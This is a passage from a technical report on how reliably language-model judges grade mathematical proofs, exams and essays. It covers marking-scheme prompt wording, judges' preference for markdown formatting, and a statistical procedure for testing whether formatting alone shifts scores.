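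Ma and colleagues then kept both documents and changed only the instructions. The flexible version lets the judge credit a valid alternative method, the strict version requires it to follow the scheme literally, and the basic version gives little guidance. The table shows the mean absolute error, with the average bias in brackets.

| Judge | Flexible | Strict | Basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.10 (−0.30) | 1.04 (+0.17) |
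| o4-mini | 1.37 (+0.76) | 1.27 (+0.40) | 1.36 (+0.72) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 (+0.63) | 1.23 (+0.32) | 1.42 (+0.83) |

The researchers conclude that strong judges can apply a scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need firmer guidance. A simpler explanation is that strict wording lowered every judge's average score by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which helped the two judges that scored too generously and hurt o3, which had almost no bias to correct. Strict wording also made all three judges worse at ranking proofs of the same problem. If a judge is merely too generous, it may be better to keep the flexible wording and subtract the bias from its scores. The differences in error are only about 0.1 points, though, and the 95% confidence intervals for the flexible version extend at least 0.12 points either way.

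Ma and colleagues also tested whether it helps to grade a proof several times or in stages. A single pass by o3 had an average error of 0.98 points over five runs, and taking the median of the five grades reduced the error to 0.93. Averaging the grades instead gave the best ranking of proofs.

In one staged version, the judge decided whether the proof was correct and listed its main mistakes, then used that list to choose a grade. This reduced o4-mini's grading error from 1.37 to 1.25 but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. In another version, the judge graded the proof, criticised its own assessment and then gave a final grade. The critique reduced o3's grading error slightly, from 1.11 to 1.06, and the final stage brought no further improvement. For o4-mini, the error rose a little. ProofGrader therefore uses the simplest of these improvements, the median of five o3 grades, with a reference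 solution, a marking scheme and flexible instructions.

The researchers tested whether this accuracy is useful in practice by having the judge choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. The proofs it chose averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a judge that only said "correct" or "incorrect", and 4.62 for the proofs the experts rated best.

ProofGrader still scored 10.8% of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. The researchers read 50 of the worst cases. In some, the judge gave undue credit to proofs that had the sections and lemmas the scheme suggested, but whose central claim was false. In others, it treated a fatal error as a missing justification. It gave partial credit to one proof that depended on an expression never being negative, although there are simple counterexamples.

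Several of the false penalties were for faults of presentation. In one geometry proof, the solver mislabelled a point, and ProofGrader treated everything that followed as unproved. In another, the solver made a false start and then gave a valid argument. The experts graded the final argument, but ProofGrader penalised the early errors. ProofGrader also sometimes penalised one flaw twice, by withholding the points for several parts of the marking scheme and then making a general deduction for a major error.

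ProofGrader would probably be less accurate elsewhere, because it graded with the same marking schemes as the experts. When the researchers gave o3 newly generated schemes, its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model wrote them. The experts could also consult an AI-generated assessment while grading, which may have brought their scores closer to the judges'.

### Strict and liberal grading of an exam

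The judges in ProofBench were mostly too generous, but Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, found that models were too harsh on students' work. They used six model configurations to grade a university discrete mathematics exam with seven questions and about 28 students. Their baseline policy required explicit evidence and complete justification. To correct its harshness, they added a liberal policy that gave partial credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation.

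The table shows the mean absolute error, in points, for single questions and for the exam total.

| Judge | Per question: baseline → liberal | Exam total: baseline → liberal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended | 2.48 → 1.88 | 12.66 → 8.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.50 → 2.01 | 12.46 → 8.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended | 2.22 → 1.89 | 14.70 → 11.79 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 2.29 → 1.87 | 15.96 → 11.25 |
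| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52 → 2.02 | 16.29 → 11.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.49 → 2.11 | 18.39 → 13.75 |

The liberal policy reduced every judge's error, but it didn't always improve how the judges ranked the students. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, it rose from 0.01 to 0.20, and it hardly changed for Claude Opus or either version of ChatGPT. With so few students, these correlations are all uncertain. Even the best configurations matched the human score exactly on only 22% of answers.

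The result is weaker evidence for liberal grading than it looks, because Sapkota and Murshed wrote the liberal policy after seeing the baseline's mistakes and then tested it on the same exam. A course with stricter human graders could produce the opposite result. Together with ProofBench, Sapkota and Murshed's result suggests that the right wording depends on which way a judge errs. Anyone setting up a judge should measure its signed bias on some human-graded solutions before deciding whether to make it stricter or more lenient.

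Their liberal prompt allows the judge to overlook poor presentation, but "it must not infer reasoning that is not present", and it has to return evidence from the student's answer. These requirements let the judge be lenient about how a student writes without being lenient about what the student has proved.

### Wording the instructions

The flexible prompt in ProofGrader is a good starting point because it deals with changed order. Under this prompt, the judge should treat the marking scheme "as advisory guidance, not a script" and give priority to mathematical validity, then the constraints of the problem, then the marking scheme, and finally the reference solution. The judge must not deduct points merely because a proof reorders the steps, uses different lemmas or takes a correct shortcut. If the proof uses another valid method, the judge matches its steps to the parts of the scheme that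 play the same logical role.

The prompt also limits false credit. An intermediate claim earns points only if the proof justifies it. A plausible claim with too little justification earns "conservative partial credit", and the judge must state what is missing.

Other researchers have reused this prompt with changes that affect its meaning. The MathArena prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* keeps the policy on alternative methods and the line about conservative partial credit, but requires the judge to follow the marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues print a version that tells the judge to award points according to the scheme's checkpoints, a line that Ma and colleagues use in their strict prompt. Two studies that report results for "ProofGrader" may therefore be testing different policies.

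For the running example, the flexible prompt has two weaknesses. It doesn't mention circular reasoning, and the line about partial credit could lead a judge to give version D a point or two for evenness, although the scheme requires a proof. The following wording keeps the prompt's flexibility about order and method, adds the exam study's rule against inferring reasoning, and covers these two cases:

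A judge should ignore step numbers, headings and the order of presentation. For each criterion, it should search the whole solution for the argument that meets it and quote the relevant words. If the solver uses a different valid method, the judge should credit the steps that serve the same logical purpose. It should accept a claim that the solver uses before proving it, provided that the proof appears somewhere in the solution and does not depend on the claim or on anything derived from it. The judge should not supply missing arguments, though the solver may use standard facts at the level of the course without proof unless the marking scheme asks for one. If a required argument is missing or circular, the judge should withhold the points for it and say what is missing, but should not deduct for the same flaw again elsewhere.

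A judge that follows these instructions should give versions A, B and C 7 points each, and D and E 4 points each, since D contains no text to quote for evenness and E contains only an argument that depends on the conclusion. It should also give full marks to the proof that factors n² − 1 as (n − 1)(n + 1). The wording combines ideas from separate studies, so a grader should test it on expert-marked solutions before relying on it. "Standard facts at the level of the course" is still vague, and listing the results a solver may assume would reduce the judge's guesswork.

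## How much does formatting alone change a judge's score?

Formatting can decide nearly every verdict when a judge compares two answers with the same content. How much it changes the score when a judge grades one solution at a time is less clear, and the studies closest to graded reasoning change the content along with the format.

### Markdown against plain prose

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured how often judges prefer markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold text. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions, ten from each of five topics, and gave each answer both in markdown and in plain prose. A judge then chose one of the two versions or called a tie. Because the content was the same, a tie was always the correct verdict.

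The measure of preference is

b = share of verdicts for markdown − share of verdicts for prose.

The measure runs from −1 (the judge always prefers prose) to +1 (it always prefers markdown). A value of +0.76 could mean that 88% of verdicts favoured markdown and 12% favoured prose, or that 80% favoured markdown, 4% favoured prose and the rest were ties. Soumik ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because a judge that favours the first answer would seem to favour markdown if the markdown version always came first. Newer models have superseded all five judges.

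| Judge | All topics | Mathematics | Factual questions | Coding | Following instructions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.80 | +0.85 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.70 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
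| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | +0.40 | −0.15 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

On mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown in all 20 comparisons. GPT-4o preferred prose in creative writing and coding but markdown on the other three topics, and these preferences offset each other to leave it nearly neutral overall. Answer order mattered far less, with a bias of at most 0.04 for any judge. The preference for longer answers ranged from −0.12 for Claude to +0.44 for Llama, for which length mattered slightly more than markdown.

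To test whether people share this preference, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs and picked the version they would rather read and use. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, about what chance would produce, so the choice seems to have been a matter of taste.

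Soumik concludes that four of the five judges are biased. Two annotators are very few, but even the top of the margin of error, about 70%, is below those four judges' rates. The check is weaker evidence for mathematics, because Soumik gives no separate human figure for it and suggests that headings and lists may help readers of technical answers. For someone grading only the reasoning, the preference is a fault even if formatting helps readers, since both versions contain the same reasoning.

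### Prompts that weaken the preference

Soumik also tried several ways of making the judges fairer. Requiring a step-by-step analysis before the verdict helped most consistently. It reduced the preference for markdown from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude, though both preferences remained strong.

Running each comparison in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as ties changed the preference for markdown by no more than 0.06. This is expected, because a judge biased toward markdown will choose it in either position.

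A third strategy combined both orders with step-by-step analysis and a rubric of five criteria. It gave the largest gains in agreement with people on 400 pairs of chat replies, from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini Flash. But the preference for markdown hardly changed, so better agreement with people doesn't show that a judge has stopped responding to format. That preference fell from +0.76 to +0.74 for Gemini Pro and from +0.40 to +0.35 for Llama, and rose from +0.68 to +0.73 for Claude.

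The best strategy also depends on the material. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal, step-by-step analysis raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%. Judging each pair in both orders lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%, because it turned conflicting verdicts into ties, which were always wrong since one answer was clearly better in every pair.

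Soumik recommends either telling judges to disregard formatting or giving all answers the same format before scoring, but tested neither. An instruction to ignore headings, like the one proposed earlier for version C, is sensible, but these results don't show that judges would follow it.

### Why comparisons exaggerate small effects

A preference of +0.76 reflects how often the judge picks markdown, not how many points markdown adds to a score. Suppose a judge that could use fractions would give the numbered version A 6.9 points out of 7 and the unlabelled version B 6.8. On a scale of whole points, both get 7. If the judge has to choose between them, it may pick A every time, and its preference for numbered steps will be +1.00.

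Random variation in the judge's scores matters too. Let δ be the number of points that formatting adds and σ the standard deviation of the random error in each score. If the errors are independent and normally distributed and the judge never calls a tie, the formatted version wins with probability

Φ(δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A preference of +0.76 means winning 88% of the time, which requires δ to be about 1.66σ. That is 0.17 points if the random error is 0.1 points, but 1.7 points if the error is a full point. The comparison alone can't show which is true.

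*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it matters whether a judge scores replies separately or compares them directly. The judges were two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models, all now old. They assessed pairs of replies that followed their instructions equally well but differed in tone or wordiness. When the judges scored each reply separately from 1 to 7, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the replies directly, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties.

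In a second test, a model rewrote the losing reply in a pair to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the replies directly and 9% when it scored them separately. Some of those flips may have been fair, since a rewrite could have made a weak reply clearer. But when the researchers gave a more assertive tone to a reply that had broken an instruction, direct comparison became much less accurate, while separate scoring stayed about as accurate as before. None of this involved headings or lists, so it supports the general point about comparisons but doesn't measure the effect of format.

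In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of judges that assess recorded speech, adding a second of silence to each end of a clip barely changed the scores from one judge, UniSRM. In direct comparisons, however, UniSRM's preference for the padded clip fell to 0.069. Other judges showed mixed effects or called many ties.

Coarse scales hide small differences by giving different replies the same score. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano score about 15,000 chat replies in several ways. Two random replies tied at least 50% of the time with accept-or-reject verdicts, 24% to 30% of the time on a 1–5 scale, and 10% to 14% of the time on a 0–100 scale. They tied 4% to 7% of the time when the judges compared every pair of replies to a question and the researchers averaged the results. The judges mostly gave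 multiples of five on the 0–100 scale, which made it coarser in practice.

A judge comparing two replies doesn't always pick a winner. When Gondara and colleagues had the judges compare a reply with itself, DeepSeek called a tie 95.8% of the time, Qwen 99.6% and Nemotron only 42.3%. Judges like DeepSeek and Qwen can recognise identical texts, but a difference in layout gives them a basis for preferring one.

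Scoring each solution separately is therefore safer for grading, but it doesn't remove the bias. If formatting adds 0.1 points and the unrounded scores are evenly spread, about one solution in ten will gain a whole point after rounding, which could matter near a pass mark. The bias matters more when a judge picks the best of several solutions of nearly equal quality, because even a tiny preference can decide the result.

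### Blank lines, spaces and indentation

The US research organisation RAND has released *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests that apply layout changes to separately scored texts. The tests change the blank lines between paragraphs, insert extra spaces within lines, or indent lines, without changing the words. They also paraphrase the texts, and submit unchanged copies to measure how much the scores vary anyway.

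The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They graded school essays from 1 to 6 and gave yes-or-no verdicts on replies from HarmBench and FORTRESS, two benchmarks of harmful requests. The table shows how often they gave the expected verdict, averaged over the four judges. For the essays, it also gives the mean absolute error.

| Change to the text | Essays: expected score | Essays: error in points | HarmBench: expected verdict | FORTRESS: expected verdict |
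|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 0.83 | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Blank lines | 35.0% | 1.30 | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Spaces within lines | 52.5% | 0.50 | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Indentation | 40.0% | 0.68 | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 0.95 | 71.7% | 57.5% |

The researchers conclude that judges are more fragile when grading essays than when giving yes-or-no verdicts, and suggest that the essays' six-level scale is the reason. A judge has more ways to miss the expected score with six levels than with two.

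The low accuracy on essays is hard to attribute to layout, because the judges gave the expected score to only 37.5% of the unchanged essays. The 35.0% after the change in blank lines is just one fewer correct verdict out of 40. That change was the only layout change that made the average size of the error larger than it was for unchanged essays. On HarmBench, all three layout changes reduced agreement with the expected verdicts, by 6 to 18 percentage points. Layout therefore seems to affect the yes-or-no verdicts more than the essay scores.

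Neither conclusion is secure, because the researchers selected only ten items from each of these benchmarks. With ten essays, one changed score moves a judge's result by 10 percentage points. The small samples also weaken their finding that layout changes do more harm than paraphrase. Layout changes reduced the share of expected verdicts more than paraphrase did on the essays and HarmBench, but not on FORTRESS. Scores also had a larger average error on paraphrased essays than on essays with extra spaces or indentation.

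### Do these effects carry over to graded reasoning?

In Soumik's experiment, three of the five judges chose the markdown answer to mathematics questions almost every time, which suggests that formatting might affect a judge's score. But those results come from ten questions, and the judges were choosing the better answer without a marking scheme. A judge that has to find three specific arguments in version B and award points for each may reward layout less, though none of the experiments above tests this.

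University-level proofs provide some direct but weak evidence. *QEDBENCH* reports the correlation between judges' scores and the density of LaTeX, the markup mathematicians use for formulas. It was +0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max, +0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick and −0.036 for GPT-5.2 Pro. The paper interprets the first two as "proof by intimidation", in which dense notation makes a broken argument look rigorous. However, a correlation of 0.169 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores, and solvers who write more formulas may also write better proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro's result gives some reason to hope that stronger judges are less influenced by notation.

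Two studies of legal reasoning seem relevant because they compare judges with expert graders, but neither isolates the effect of format. For the German law benchmark described earlier, Nagl and colleagues had experts grade 45 solutions to 15 cases. Each case had one solution by a person, one by a person with AI help, and one by a model. The main judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.76 on human-written solutions and 0.64 on model-written ones. In a test of whether the judge could replace a human reviewer, it matched or beat three of five reviewers on the human-written solutions and none on the model-written ones.

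The 15 model-written solutions are too few to rule out chance as the reason for the lower correlation, and they also differed in content from the human-written ones. Polished presentation may still have hidden weak reasoning from the judge. Agreement was lowest on presentation and form, but it also fell on model-written solutions for qualities that have little to do with layout. On whether the result was correct, the correlation was 0.76 for human-written solutions and 0.62 for model-written ones. Nagl and colleagues also found disagreement over solutions that reached their result by a different route from the reference, which reformatting wouldn't solve.

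The second study used the exam that qualifies lawyers to decide public procurement disputes in Poland. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three models each write a judgment in the same case. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both graded the judgments. GPT-4o had the criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model that wrote the judgment | Substance, out of 90: committee → GPT-4o | Style and language, out of 10: committee → GPT-4o |
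|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 → 80 | 7 → 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 → 82 | 7 → 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 → 77 | 3 → 8 |

By the researchers' own figures, GPT-4o gave the three judgments 188 more points in total than the committee did. Only 7 of those points were for style and language, although the researchers say that GPT-4o overvalued stylistic conformity and verbosity. On the use of legal provisions, GPT-4o gave each judgment 28 out of 30, while the committee gave each 0.

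Good style might still have raised the scores for substance through a halo effect. The committee found that GPT-4.1's judgment looked like a professional document until they read it closely. But a halo effect can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also gave 77 points for substance to Bielik's judgment, which the committee said resembled a draft outline. GPT-4o may instead have failed to check the law. Three texts are too few to separate these explanations, and the researchers converted all three to markdown before GPT-4o graded them. The committee also knew that AI had written the judgments, which may have made its grading harsher.

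Measuring the effect of format alone requires changing how a solution is presented while keeping its reasoning, including any mistakes, the same. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a prompt for rewriting proofs this way. The model must keep every claim and justification, add nothing, and leave apparent errors uncorrected.

### When clear presentation deserves credit

People like some formatting too, and may have good reasons. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 votes on a French government-backed website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting. Adjusting for length and language as well reduced the figure to 11%. For an answer that would otherwise have a 50% chance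 of winning, these increases in odds would raise that chance to about 54% and 53% respectively.

We can't tell from the votes whether the bold text helped readers or merely attracted them. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted ranking measured ability better. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both rankings. Removing every effect of presentation could also remove something readers value.

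Clear presentation is a fair criterion when people need to follow or use the solution, as with a textbook proof or a lawyer's opinion for a client or court. The grader should announce the criterion beforehand and score it separately, so that anyone can see how many points it contributed. The marking scheme in the running example has no such criterion, so versions A and B should both get 7.

Graders who reward presentation often give it a small share of the points. The Polish exam allots 10 of 100 points to style and language. In the German benchmark, seven dimensions tied to the steps of legal reasoning carry 90 of the 100 points. Nagl and colleagues found that scoring only those seven did not change the ranking of the models on either set of exam cases.

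A presentation criterion also needs careful wording. *ReasFlow* (2026) describes an AI system for applied mathematics research, and its proof-review prompt reserves 10 of 100 points for formalism and formatting. The judge must withhold all 10 if a proof is a wall of text without formulas or lacks a basic framework, such as the words "Proof:" and "Q.E.D." Versions A and B contain neither phrase, so both could lose the 10 points although they are easy to follow. A better criterion would be whether a reader can tell what each claim depends on. Version B could then earn full credit without numbered steps, and a neatly numbered proof could lose points for an ambiguous reference to "the result above".

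Even when the points for presentation are capped, formatting can still affect the other scores through a halo effect. A grader testing for an effect of format should therefore check the points for reasoning as well as the total.

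## How can one test whether format is driving the scores?

The direct test is to change a solution's layout without changing its reasoning, and check whether the score changes more than it does when the judge grades the same text twice. A judge that gives every solution 5 points would show no effect of layout, so the test also needs a control to check that the judge responds to reasoning. In the running example, the same judge must take off about 3 points when the evenness argument is missing.

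### The procedure

These steps are for a judge that scores each solution separately.

1. Choose the format changes and the largest acceptable shift before grading anything.
2. Apply the changes with a program where possible.
3. Check that the content survived, and read a sample of the pairs.
4. Make matching versions in which a required argument is missing.
5. Grade every version several times, in separate calls and random order, without telling the judge where a solution came from.
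6. Compare the differences between formats with the differences between repeated grades of identical text.
7. Report the mean signed shift, the share of changed verdicts and any change in the ranking of solvers.

### Making pairs that differ only in format

It is best to test one change at a time, such as removing step numbers or merging paragraphs, so that you know which one affected the scores. The changes should resemble what solvers do and should not alter anything the marking scheme may fairly reward. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for auditing judges in which a planning model proposes the edits. In the paper's demonstration, it left out changes in length because the rubric rewarded depth. For proofs, changes in order need a separate test, and headings that carry part of the argument have to stay.

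The safest way to change only the format is to use a program. If it only removes step numbers and line breaks, a second program can strip those from both versions and check that the remaining text is identical. Versions A and B of the running example fail this check because B joins A's first two sentences with "and". The difference is trivial, but a stricter test would compare A with a copy that lacks only the numbers and line breaks.

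*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) shows how much unchecked pairs can distort results. The study measured how well judges could tell faithful answers from invented ones, and a language model wrote the Turkish answers. By mistake, that model had the same 5-token limit as the judges, which only had to reply with a letter. Most of its invented answers broke off after a word or two of filler, such as "of course". One judge, GLM-5.2, picked the faithful answer about 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English.

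This 32-point gap was an artifact of the token limit. When Ballı raised the limit, GLM-5.2 picked the faithful Turkish answer every time. The gap had appeared with 50 items and again with 500, and a controlled experiment had seemed to link it to the model that wrote the answers. No statistical check had revealed the error, and Ballı found it only by reading the raw texts. In a test of format, a rewriter that cut off the last line of each proof could similarly create a false penalty for the new layout.

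Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each condition. If a share p of the pairs is faulty, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one faulty pair is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 30% of pairs are faulty, a sample of 15 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one faulty pair. If 5% are faulty, a sample of 20 would include none more than a third of the time, and it would take 90 pairs to have a 99% chance of including one. A string comparison can check every pair with almost no effort. Ballı tested one on 50 sentences, using a program that changed a number in most of them but deliberately skipped 20, and the comparison caught all 20 skipped edits.

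Edits by a language model are harder to check. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. As a control, the researchers asked a model to pad sentences without changing their meaning, and three people checked the results. In one batch of 46 pairs, at least two of the three annotators thought the claim had changed in 67.4% of cases, because padding such as "as is well known" asserts something new. Three revisions of the prompt did not fix this, but a program that rejected a fixed list of phrases cut the rate to 10.9%. All 20 of the study's format changes passed the human check, which is encouraging for tests of layout.

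Published benchmarks can contain faulty pairs too. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that they had to withdraw an earlier version of their benchmark. It was meant to compare instructions with the same meaning, but one instruction reversed what the answers meant, so judges looked less consistent than they were. Also, when judges compared two texts, the correct answer always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect.

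The test solutions should also be about as long as real ones, because a result from very short texts may not hold for a full proof. Ballı measured how often judges preferred an answer with a markdown bullet in front of it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the bulleted version 24% to 43% of the time for answers of one or two words, but 81% of the time for answers of 16 words or more. GLM-5.2's preference for the bullet fell from about 90% to 65% as answers got longer. Ballı always showed the two versions in the same order, so position may have affected these percentages.

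### Separating format from random variation

The judge's input shouldn't include labels that reveal a solution's source. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that putting "GPT-2:" in front of an answer lowered the score Llama 3.1 8B gave it by an average of 0.38 points on a scale of 1 to 10, while "GPT-4:" made almost no difference. Notes saying that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered the score by 1.56 points. A program should therefore remove solvers' names, earlier grades and labels such as "reformatted". It should also mix the differently formatted versions within one run, so that an unannounced update to the judge can't affect only one format.

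The right baseline for measuring the effect of format is the judge's own score for the original text. The RAND harness built by Dev and colleagues instead counts how often a judge gives the expected score, which mixes the judge's ordinary mistakes with the effect of format. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* by adding typos and other surface noise to texts and comparing each judge's verdicts on the noisy and clean versions.

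Some verdicts would have changed even if the text had not. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, subtract them:

excess = share of verdicts that change between versions − share that change between identical runs.

In one study, language models judged whether AI agents had followed a safety policy, and the researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning. GPT-5.4-mini changed about 8% of its verdicts after the rewording, but it also changed 6.8% when nothing had changed, an excess of 1.1 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 4% after the rewording and 0.7% when nothing had changed, an excess of 3.6 points. The rewording therefore affected Claude more, even though GPT-5.4-mini changed more verdicts overall. The same subtraction works when a solution's format changes instead of the policy's wording.

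Unreadable replies should stay in the count. Gemini 3 Flash often returned output that the program couldn't parse. Its excess was 7.6 points if unreadable replies to reworded policies were excluded, and 26.6 points if each was counted as a changed verdict.

A very noisy judge can make the excess look small. Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded the instructions given to judges that rated the coherence of summaries. When they called Claude Haiku 4.5 directly, it agreed with itself on 99.8% of identical requests and 79.2% of reworded ones, a loss of 20.6 points. Inside an agent program, the figures fell to 68.4% and 56.0%. The loss shrank to 12.4 points because the judge already disagreed with itself more often on identical requests. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret a result if the judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

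### Shifts, changed verdicts and rankings

The mean signed shift is the average of the score in the new format minus the score in the old one. It can reveal a small, consistent preference that barely affects the share of changed verdicts. Suppose a judge gives a plain solution 7 in 50% of runs and the numbered version 7 in 60%, and gives 6 in all other runs. Numbering raises the average score by 0.1 points. The two versions get different scores 50% of the time, but two grades of the same version already differ 49% of the time on average, so numbering adds only one percentage point of disagreement.

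In general, if pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of score k for the two versions, the expected excess is

½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)².

The squares make small differences in probability almost disappear.

The share of changed verdicts can reveal effects that cancel out in the mean. If numbering adds a point to half of the solutions and takes one from the other half, the mean stays the same even though every score has changed. Changes near a pass mark are worth counting separately. In the study by Weng and colleagues, scores under the original and reworded policies had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.94, but 2.9% to 7.4% of items still moved between pass and fail.

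Format can also change how solvers rank, because they format their solutions differently. If numbering the steps adds 0.2 points, a model that always numbers them can overtake one that never does and is 0.1 points better. One can check this by ranking the solvers by average score twice, first with the original formats and then with every solution in the same format.

### Does the judge notice a missing argument?

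Chen and colleagues show that a judge's stability under harmless edits doesn't limit how badly it can miss meaningful ones. For example, a judge that always gives the same score is perfectly stable but misses every meaningful edit. A judge that changes its score after any edit would pass a test of sensitivity, so a report should give both stability and sensitivity results for the same judge.

Deleting the words "One of the consecutive integers k and k + 1 is even, so" from step 3 of version A creates its control. This leaves k(k + 1) = 2m without a reason, so the solution deserves 4 points, like version D. Deleting the whole step would leave the numbers 1, 2 and 4, which could alert the judge to the gap. Copying the complete and damaged versions without step numbers or line breaks brings the total to four texts. The table shows how three imaginary judges might score them.

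| Judge | Complete, numbered | Complete, plain | Gap, numbered | Gap, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the marking scheme | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives everything 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Trusts numbered steps | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

The third judge gives complete proofs the same score in both formats, since neither can score above 7, but most of its deduction for the missing step disappears when the damaged proof is numbered. The test set therefore needs flawed solutions, because perfect ones would not reveal this difference. Deleting the step should lower the score by about 3 points in each format, not just on average.

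Hassell and colleagues ran both kinds of test on three judges. The datasets included MT-Bench, where judges rate conversations from 1 to 10, and GSM8K, where they decide whether a solution to a school arithmetic problem is correct. The ranges show the results with edits by two models, Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3.

| Judge | MT-Bench: harmless edits that changed the verdict | MT-Bench: damaging edits detected | GSM8K: harmless edits that changed the verdict | GSM8K: damaging edits detected |
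|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.7–6.0% | 62.9–65.4% | 0.7% | 41.1–54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.7–12.2% | 65.4–68.9% | 0.3–0.6% | 48.6–67.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.4–2.8% | 47.4–53.0% | 3.6–3.9% | 9.2–10.0% |

On MT-Bench, Gemma looks the most reliable if you consider only harmless edits, but it detected the least damage. On GSM8K, Luna and DeepSeek almost never responded to harmless edits and gave the right verdict on at least 96% of the original solutions. However, they missed a third to over half of the damaging edits.

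Some of those misses may be reasonable, because the tool's damaging edits include breaking a requirement about the form of the reply, which needn't make the mathematics wrong. The detection rates also changed by 7.5 points on average depending on which model made the edits, while the response to harmless edits changed by only 0.5. Deleting something worth a known number of marks in the marking scheme is a cleaner control. Hassell and colleagues could also have missed a small format effect, since their MT-Bench demonstration ignores any change of up to one point.

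Chen and colleagues found a similar gap for scientific claims. At comparable levels of stability, seven judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of pairs with the same meaning but changed them on only 31.9% of pairs where people agreed that the claim had become too strong. Format changes altered just 2.9% of verdicts, so that figure alone would have made the judges look much better than they were.

### How small a shift is small enough?

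A shift that isn't significantly different from zero may still be large if the sample is too small to measure it precisely. An equivalence test can show that the shift is small. The tester first sets a margin Δ, the largest average shift that would be acceptable, and then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true shift of −Δ or lower and the other to rule out a true shift of +Δ or higher. Both tests succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.

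For n pairs with a mean shift of d and a standard deviation of s, the interval is approximately

d ± 1.645 × s/√n.

Suppose the mean shift is 0.10 points, the standard deviation of the paired differences is 1.0, and the margin is 0.25.

| Pairs | Standard error | 90% interval | Inside ±0.25? | p-value for a difference from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.071 | −0.02 to 0.22 | Yes | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.141 | −0.13 to 0.33 | No | 0.48 |

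Neither shift differs significantly from zero, but only the larger sample rules out a shift of 0.25. The smaller sample is inconclusive about whether format matters, so more data is needed.

A real difference can also pass an equivalence test if it is small enough. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of two systems that adjust sound, on a five-point scale, and found a mean difference of 0.115 with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229. The interval excludes zero, so one system was probably slightly better, but the whole interval is within the margin of 0.25.

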